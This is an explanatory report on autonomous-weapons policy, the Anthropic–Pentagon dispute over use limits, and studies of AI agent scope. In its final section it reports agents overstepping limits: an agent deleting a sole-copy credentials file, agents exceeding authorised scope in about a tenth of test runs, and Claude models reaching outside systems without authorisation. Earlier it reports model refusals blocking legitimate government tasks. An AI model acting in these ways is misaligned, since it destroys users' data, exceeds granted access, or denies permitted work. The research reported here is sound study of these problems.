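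The exemption could be read more strictly. An operator would have to supervise the dog, and a lawyer could refuse to call it defence if the army had sent the dog towards the tanks. There is no public sign that the US military has used the exemption in this way. But a programme office that considers its weapon exempt does not have to consult the officials who would normally review it, so they might never see the case.

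The department also dropped the requirement that a supervised weapon be located beside the people it defends. Scharre explains that a crew near a weapon has physical control over it and can, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctions. Under the 2023 text, the supervisor can be far away and depend on a network. Breaking Defense reads this as allowing a weapon to keep firing if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. That reading seems too broad, because the exemption covers only weapons that an operator supervises, and nobody can supervise a weapon they cannot see or stop. But the exemption has no rule for what the weapon should do when the link fails.

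The 2012 text barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not repeat this rule, but it excludes any weapon with a mode in which the department intends it to act autonomously. A drone designed to look for its own targets once jamming begins would have such a mode, so it would still need senior review. The two texts have much the same effect here, as long as officials are candid about what they intend the drone to do.

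Some of the stricter provisions deal directly with slippage. Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential", but it applies only to weapons that have already had a senior review, so it does not cover a gun that was exempt from the start. The written record helps with such weapons, since someone must at least decide that the exemption applies. Before 2023, according to Scharre, the acquisition process did not require anyone to ask whether it did.

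Michael Horowitz, who then ran the policy at the Pentagon, told reporters that the 2023 changes to the directive were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He said the department's bureaucracy had determined the timing, and the 2012 text did carry an expiry date of November 2022. Horowitz also said that the directive does not cover the science and technology stage, which includes early prototypes and field experiments. An American laboratory could therefore test software that picks out soldiers before senior officials reviewed it.

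### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. Three months after that deadline, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a new version and kept it internal, although it released the previous two.

The White House memorandum doesn't mention target types, so it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or drop the word "materiel". It does tell agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and an official might count senior review among these. But it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Someone drafting the new directive could cite the first passage to widen the exemptions or the second to require that an operator always be able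 to stop the weapon.

The order for an annual review may matter more in the long run. The first version of the directive lasted a little over ten years. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Republican senator Mike Rounds says a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, which is a fair argument for frequent reviews. They would also let officials respond sooner to an accident. But anyone who wants a looser limit gets a new chance every year, and small yearly changes would attract less attention than one large revision after a decade.

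Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the Pentagon might relax its thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy and keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". But the directive contains no such requirement. A Pentagon official seemed to make the same mistake in June, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have meant only that people decide when to switch autonomous weapons on.

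This confusion makes the rewrite harder to judge. If the new text allowed a weapon to attack tanks without approval for each shot, many people would think the Pentagon had abandoned a rule requiring a human decision, but that rule never existed. Exempting such a weapon from senior review even when it is used offensively would be a real change, but readers would notice it only by comparing the old and new exemptions.

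Horowitz, who has since left government, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. That preference plausibly protects against misidentification, since no commander wants a gun that shoots down friendly jets. It protects much less against widening the exception, since a weapon that reliably found and killed enemy soldiers would also satisfy a commander who cared about reliability. Horowitz wants Congress to require by law that a human make the decision to use force.

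Outside experts have also suggested changes to the definitions. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be, and argues that the current examples would probably exclude a class as broad as "any hostile soldier". If the Pentagon said so explicitly, it would close an indirect route around the machine-target limit.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, arguing that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring software that compiles target lists under the directive, but the Pentagon would then have to decide whether an officer's approval of each target made the system semi-autonomous. If the Pentagon decided that it did, the software would still not be subject to senior review or the machine-target limit.

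### What Congress has asked for

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Pete Hegseth a week after the presidential memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent American weapons from killing American troops, and requested answers by 26 June. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians or friendly troops, to make the host government close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked what protected local civilians, and whether allies knew that autonomous weapons were in their territory or crossing it.

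These questions are mostly about misidentification. None of the six is about whether the Pentagon plans to change the types of target that weapons may select. A rule allowing attacks only on machines would not resolve them, since a weapon that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile and shoots it down is already aiming at a machine. Gallego told NOTUS about a broader worry, that removing people from the decision would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS reported on the letter in June.

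Congress has tightened one part of the process by requiring the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it waives the directive's requirements. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, each notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its likely duration. This doesn't stop the Pentagon from approving a weapon that targets people, but some members of Congress would learn of a wartime exception soon after it was granted, which the directive itself doesn't guarantee.

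The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing review process into law. Designers would have to give operators a way to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures and near misses. Outsiders have no count today of how often weapons mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone, and those records could eventually supply one.

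The Senate's approach could loosen the rule on target types while making it more durable, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but only Congress can change a law. The bill that the committee largely copied keeps the word "materiel" but drops some of the directive's other conditions, including "local defense". If the final law also omits those conditions, it would protect the ban on exempt weapons selecting people as targets, but make it easier to use those weapons against crewed machines in more places.

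The same Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it is not an attempt to stop autonomous weapons. It also gives a large job to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the department decide most of them. In the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

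Even a strict text would depend on people following it. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials said these projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The guidelines cover matters such as responsible design, and the finding is not evidence that anyone has broken the rules on target types. But part of the protection in the 2023 directive comes from the department's AI principles, so the finding is a reason to doubt that engineers will always follow the directive.

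### Buying anti-drone weapons faster

Hegseth issued a five-page memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the defence of American bases and infrastructure against drones. Most of it concerns paperwork. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes orders to find faster ways to approve radio frequencies and to create a single process for approving software. For tested systems, software approval should take days or weeks instead of months. A task force, JIATF-401, will collect hazard assessments and technical data so that each safety review does not have to start from scratch.

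In the memo, Hegseth also told officials who review or approve anti-drone requests to treat delay as an operational risk. He issued a corrected version on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) says that senior officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Hegseth wrote in both versions that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

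None of the reported provisions gives a weapon more autonomy. A base that receives a jammer in two weeks instead of six months may still have a soldier decide when to switch it on. Faster approval does not change a weapon's target library, and a gun that waits for an operator to select each drone is still semi-autonomous. Most of these weapons are probably exempt from senior review anyway.

Still, hurried buying could weaken the limit. An official who delays a gun because its software sometimes labels light aircraft as drones now has to report the delay as a risk, while a colleague who approves the gun without asking about such errors has nothing similar to report. This difference matters more at American bases than at the front in Ukraine, because many more crewed aircraft fly over the United States, which makes a "drone" label less reliable there.

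Hegseth's supporters can argue that caution also kills people. A base that spends a year choosing the perfect system has no protection during that year, and the old procedures seldom required anyone to account for that. Requiring officials to record the harm from refusing a system would be reasonable if they also had to record the risk of approving one. The memo does keep some checks. It speeds up software approval only for tested systems, and weapons still need legal reviews. The corrected version sends completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, which is also under orders to remove delays.

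Hegseth is also creating a headquarters for autonomous warfare, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander and to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. According to the Pentagon memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs.

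A command responsible for these weapons could make the limit easier to enforce, because one commander would answer for how they are used. It would also have strong influence over each annual review of the directive, and an interest in rules that let it field more weapons. As the force of uncrewed vehicles grows, the 2023 exemption for defending them will apply more often, even without further changes to its wording.

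### Other countries' policies

Outside the United States, governments have said much more about human control than about target types. Ukraine may distinguish between people and other targets, but that depends on whether its ban on autonomous attacks covers only people or all targets. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic reported in 2023 that China, Israel, the United Kingdom and several other countries were investing heavily in autonomous weapons and had resisted calls to negotiate a treaty since talks began in 2014. The clinic works with Human Rights Watch and supports a treaty.

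China would ban a narrower set of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal ones that run without human control for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances and can learn to expand their own functions. Few militaries would want such a weapon. The description doesn't distinguish between human and machine targets, so it would exclude a drone that attacked only soldiers and could be switched off, as well as one that attacked only tanks and could be switched off.

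In a policy published the same year, the British government rejected weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. That standard could require closer supervision of an attack on soldiers than of an attack on a missile, but the policy leaves the decision to the people applying it. Israel has generally argued that the existing law of war is enough. Whether a target is a person or a machine is not decisive under that law, which requires a commander to ask whether the target is military and how many civilians the attack might harm.

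These governments never adopted a machine-target limit in these policies, so they cannot be said to have widened one. Any restraint they show takes other forms. The American exemption is therefore an unusual place to look for a global trend. China or Israel might be able to let a weapon select soldiers without visibly changing its policy.

### What happened in Geneva

A treaty could give all these countries a common rule. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Just Security. Governments have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Any member can block decisions there because they require consensus. In September 2026, an expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*,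 calls heavily watered down. The report's recommendations, including any about people and objects, are not binding.

The convention's members met for five days in November to decide what to do next. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. Løvold, whose newsletter follows the talks and openly favours a treaty, reports that the draft text grew weaker during the meeting. By Thursday evening, some governments had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and another draft sentence suggested the protocol would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

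The majority kept making concessions in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft contained the wording "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, both terms were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

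The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate matters most for rules on target types. The phrase would have clearly covered the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit those that target objects. The final wording doesn't rule out such a proposal, but supporters can't cite it when another government says the subject is outside the mandate. Russia and the United States can each veto any rule that results.

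Governments in the majority do not necessarily support a ban on targeting people. Some may mainly want a requirement for human control, and others may want to prohibit only weapons whose effects nobody can predict. A country could vote to open negotiations without having decided between these positions. The defeat in November therefore shows how little Russia and the United States were willing to promise, but not how many of the other governments would have accepted a machine-target limit.

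Løvold concludes that countries serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. That would free them from the veto, but Russia and the United States could stay out of the resulting treaty, as they did with the landmine ban.

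## Do AI companies and their military customers keep limits on use?

A company that sells AI to an army can write limits into the contract even if governments don't agree on a treaty. Several large American AI companies once had rules against military use or weapons work, but most have loosened or dropped them since 2024. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare, and in 2026 the Pentagon stopped using Claude.

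### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Software found and labelled objects in the footage, and analysts decided whether any of them mattered. ARI calls this a non-lethal use "with lethal implications", because an object the software labelled can end up on a list of targets.

The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. In 2024 Palantir partnered with Anthropic and Amazon to offer Claude to military and spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Claude is a language model, so it works mainly with text. iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site, reports that Claude sorted and analysed intelligence inside Maven. Software now did some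 of the analysts' reading as well as labelling pictures, but people still chose what to attack.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many teams work at once and staff may have prepared much of the list before the war. The software suggested targets, and people decided which to strike. ARI thinks it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess so many recommendations.

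One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

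Maven's purpose has expanded from labelling video to helping produce a list of strikes. A machine-target limit would never have applied, because Maven is not a weapon and an officer approves the targets. Officially, people still decide whether to act on the software's suggestions, as they did in 2017, but they now do less of the work behind each decision themselves. Bode worries about the same change among air defence crews, on a much smaller scale.

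### How the companies changed their rules

Google worked on Maven at the start. After thousands of its employees protested, it decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. This pledge was fairly close to a machine-target limit, because a system for shooting down drones is not mainly meant to injure anyone. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025.

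OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it narrowed the ban to developing or using weapons. In December 2024 it announced a project with Anduril to improve defences against drones. Within about 14 months, it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

| Date | Company | Change | What the company still ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Adopted principles after the Maven protests | Weapons mainly meant to injure people |
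| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped its general ban on military use | Developing or using weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence with Claude | Designing or using weapons, among other things |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors | Military use by most other customers |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Began work with Anduril on defence against drones | The project covered only uncrewed aircraft |
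| February 2025 | Google | Deleted its pledge on weapons | No specific kind of weapon |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
| By late February 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work | Whatever the law forbids |
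| May 2026 | Google, OpenAI and five others | Accepted "any lawful use" on classified networks | Whatever the law forbids |

OpenAI began with an anti-drone project and soon afterwards permitted much wider use, which fits the sequence sceptics predict. But the first step may not have led to the second. Google accepted the same terms at about the same time without starting with an anti-drone project, and both companies were responding to the same customer.

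Anthropic also loosened its rules, but it refused to allow two uses. It began with one exception for intelligence work, and by January 2026 it let the Pentagon do many things that ordinary customers could not.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic's terms for military work always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For some time, the Pentagon seemed untroubled by these restrictions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives these details and describes how the relationship broke down.

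In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the same two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

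In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them and proper guardrails did not yet exist. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

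Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was partly temporary, because the company's stated reasons for it would disappear if models became reliable and the guardrails existed. The ban on surveillance doesn't have this weakness, because more capable models would make surveillance worse.

Anthropic also had no way to enforce the clause. According to the California court, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. If an officer had used Claude to help a weapon choose soldiers as targets, Anthropic might never have found out. It had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word, and on people inside the department or its contractors to object if it didn't.

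### An exception for missile defence

The dispute also produced something close to a machine-target limit in a private contract. In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would interfere if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them.

There are conflicting accounts of the answer. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), people familiar with the administration's view say that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. Michael later told the California court that the department would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" to ask for an exception. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract had allowed "missile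 defense and similar uses". Amodei told Hegseth again in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

The drafts matter more than the conversation because, if the spokesman described them correctly, they would have let the Pentagon use Claude against missiles without calling anyone. A missile has nobody aboard, so the exception resembled a rule allowing only uncrewed targets and would have been much narrower than the American directive's exemption for materiel targets. But "similar uses" is vague: it presumably included attack drones, and a Pentagon lawyer could have argued that it also included crewed bombers that launch missiles.

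The case was fairly far from current practice, since Aegis and Patriot already shoot down missiles automatically without a language model. Michael was using it to test a principle. A Pentagon official told Albergotti why the department objected: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

Whoever writes a list of exceptions in peacetime will leave something out, and a commander under attack can't wait for lawyers to amend a contract. However, the Pentagon's own directive also works by exception. Officials can waive the directive's review in urgent cases, whereas only Anthropic could have waived a term in its contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic apparently agreed that software may attack missiles by itself, but they disagreed about who should decide on further exceptions.

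A second quarrel made this worse. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. But Michael cited the incident as evidence that Anthropic might interfere with operations.

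### What the government did

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

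Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

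Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misused a law meant to stop enemies from sabotaging military systems. Her order permanently blocked the measures before the court, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers and left it free to drop Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

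The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority saw "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a separate 2018 law. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

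The contract clause binds the customer, whereas the built-in restrictions are refusals trained into the model. Whether models reliably keep to such limits is a different problem. Judge Lin described one case in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An army could reasonably worry about a refusal in the middle of an operation, but the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Judge Lin found nothing in the government's evidence to explain why those tests would miss such a fault.

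On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

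The Pentagon has finished removing Claude anyway. iNews24, citing a BBC story, reports that the Pentagon planned to finish by the end of August but took until early October because so many systems depended on the model. The military has turned to Google, xAI and OpenAI instead. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were already introducing advanced models tuned for military use. A win in court could clear Anthropic's name and reopen work with contractors, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

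### What the other companies accepted

By the end of February, Google, OpenAI and xAI had changed their terms to allow "any lawful purpose" as the Pentagon defines it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. xAI was then the only one of the three that officials said had also agreed to classified work. In May the Pentagon announced similar contracts for classified networks with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Meta was not on the list, which Claw Times, a small news site, repeated from The Guardian.

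A clause allowing any lawful use does not restrict autonomous weapons to machine targets, because neither American law nor the Pentagon's directive forbids autonomous weapons that select people as targets. If senior officials approved such a weapon and its use was otherwise lawful, a supplier that had accepted the clause could not object under its contract. The supplier would depend on the Pentagon's policy for any such limit, and the department is now rewriting that policy.

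OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, in a deal announced hours after the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He runs a rival company and wrote the memo on the day he lost the contract, so his opinion alone is weak evidence. A technical safeguard could in principle limit use more effectively than Anthropic's clause, which the company had no way to enforce. Whether this one does depends on what it blocks and whether the Pentagon can have it changed.

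Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Security Management reports. If so, Anthropic's limits on those two uses would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Parnell said that no company should dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions.

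### Pressure or democratic control?

The limits may have given way to money and state power. Google dropped its pledge about 11 months before Hegseth's order, when no official was publicly threatening AI companies, so competition for government work is a likelier explanation than coercion. By 2026 there was coercion too. Anthropic told the appeals court that the label could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, far more than its Pentagon agreement. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

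The other reading is that an elected government rightly replaced private rules with public ones. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him if his judgement about weapons is poor. The majority in Washington wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". A company that can forbid one military use could later forbid another, perhaps for reasons that people who supported Anthropic would dislike. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

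This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Washington Post, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that the way to handle such a disagreement was to cancel the contract. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so its refusal could delay the Pentagon but not stop it.

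The democratic argument also depends on a public rule having replaced the private one. So far the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare with a promise to obey the law, which has no such ban. Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set these terms instead of leaving a defence secretary and a chief executive to haggle over them. A law would meet the objection to unelected executives setting the limits, and it would bind every supplier equally, so a company could not lose business by insisting on it.

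### The limits that survived

Anthropic kept its two limits as company policy, but they no longer restrict the Pentagon, because it uses other companies' models. The limits held until the Pentagon objected to them, and it could then replace Anthropic within about seven months.

The promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons has lasted better. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they would require human involvement in any decision to use them. During the dispute with Anthropic, a senior defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon would keep a "human in the loop" on those decisions. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would ban AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons by law, according to the Arms Control Association. Like Anthropic's ban, this promise is hard for outsiders to check, but the military adopted it as its own policy and has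 shown little wish to drop it.

Anthropic offered to permit automatic attacks on missiles, the Pentagon wanted that permission, and neither side proposed removing it. They had not agreed on any of the targets that fall between a missile and a person, including tanks, radars and piloted aircraft.

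## Do AI agents stay within the tasks they are given?

Anthropic's contract limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, but a contract cannot make software keep to the task its user intended. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an AI agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old backup but holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted all five files, whereas a cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

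Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent's task scope is the actions and resources that someone has authorised for a job. Users seldom write the scope out in full. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not tell it to keep the login details, but plainly would not want them deleted.

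The simplest way to limit an agent's scope is an instruction, such as "delete only temporary files". Instructions are easy to write and change, but they work only if the model follows them. Developers can also train a model to stay within its task and to ask when the task is unclear. Training applies to every job, including those where the user forgot to mention a danger, but nobody can inspect a trained model and know exactly what it will refuse to do.

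Permissions limit an agent from outside the model. An agent that doesn't have the password to a database can't delete it, whatever the agent's instructions or training. A sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where the agent works, restricts many actions at once. Permissions are the firmest kind of limit, but people can set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a misconfigured test had connected the models to the internet.

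### Do users loosen the limits?

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. For its study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers had built on Claude. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but could examine the customers' agents only one action at a time.

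People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. The rise was gradual, which suggests that people came to trust the tool as they used it. But everyone starts with manual approval, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who distrusted the tool may also have given up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group.

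Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people continue to oversee Claude as they gain experience, but they do it by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than by approving each step.

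That is a reasonable reading, but the interruptions don't show that users would catch an agent exceeding its task. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A few of these may have involved unauthorised actions, but none of the five main reasons was specifically about them. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more steering.

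The median turn length was around 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users had begun to trust the tool with more ambitious work.

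Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Giving the agent more freedom was sensible if it had improved that much, so loosening human control isn't always careless. A commander could likewise reasonably rely more on a gun that had stopped making mistakes.

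The figures for other companies' agents are less reassuring. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has thousands of them, so the tasks that are hardest to follow get the least supervision. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked the results, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

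Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where a user can test the code and usually restore the old version.

There is little independent evidence about how users behave. Of the outside studies Anthropic cites, two are most relevant. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, which fits the pattern in Claude Code. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by humans. Neither study covers the models of 2026. Anthropic has the best data, but it also sells the product, and it uses its own study to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

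So users do loosen the limits, at least by no longer approving each step. The study doesn't show whether they also give agents access to more of their files and accounts. One kind of loosening can happen without the other. The Phalanx gun's list of targets grew, for example, while an operator stayed in charge of the new ones.

### How often agents do more than users asked

Qu and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their scope on harmless tasks, using about 7,500 runs. They wrote 500 tasks that an agent could finish without touching anything off limits, and tested them on four programming tools using six models in total. They counted a run as "overeager" if the agent changed something it was not authorised to change, or read something sensitive such as a stored password. On average, 10.8 per cent of runs were overeager.

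The table gives the share of overeager runs for the three models that they tried in every tool.

| Tool | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The choice of tool mattered more than the choice of model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in more than a quarter of runs inside Claude Code but in about one in a hundred inside OpenHands, which pauses for confirmation before continuing. Qu and colleagues disabled the tools' permission checks, so the Claude Code figure is closer to what a user would get with automatic approval than with the default settings.

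Asking first did not clearly reduce the share of tasks completed. OpenHands completed 74.8 per cent of its tasks and Claude Code 69.9 per cent, but Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that had timed out, which may have inflated its figure.

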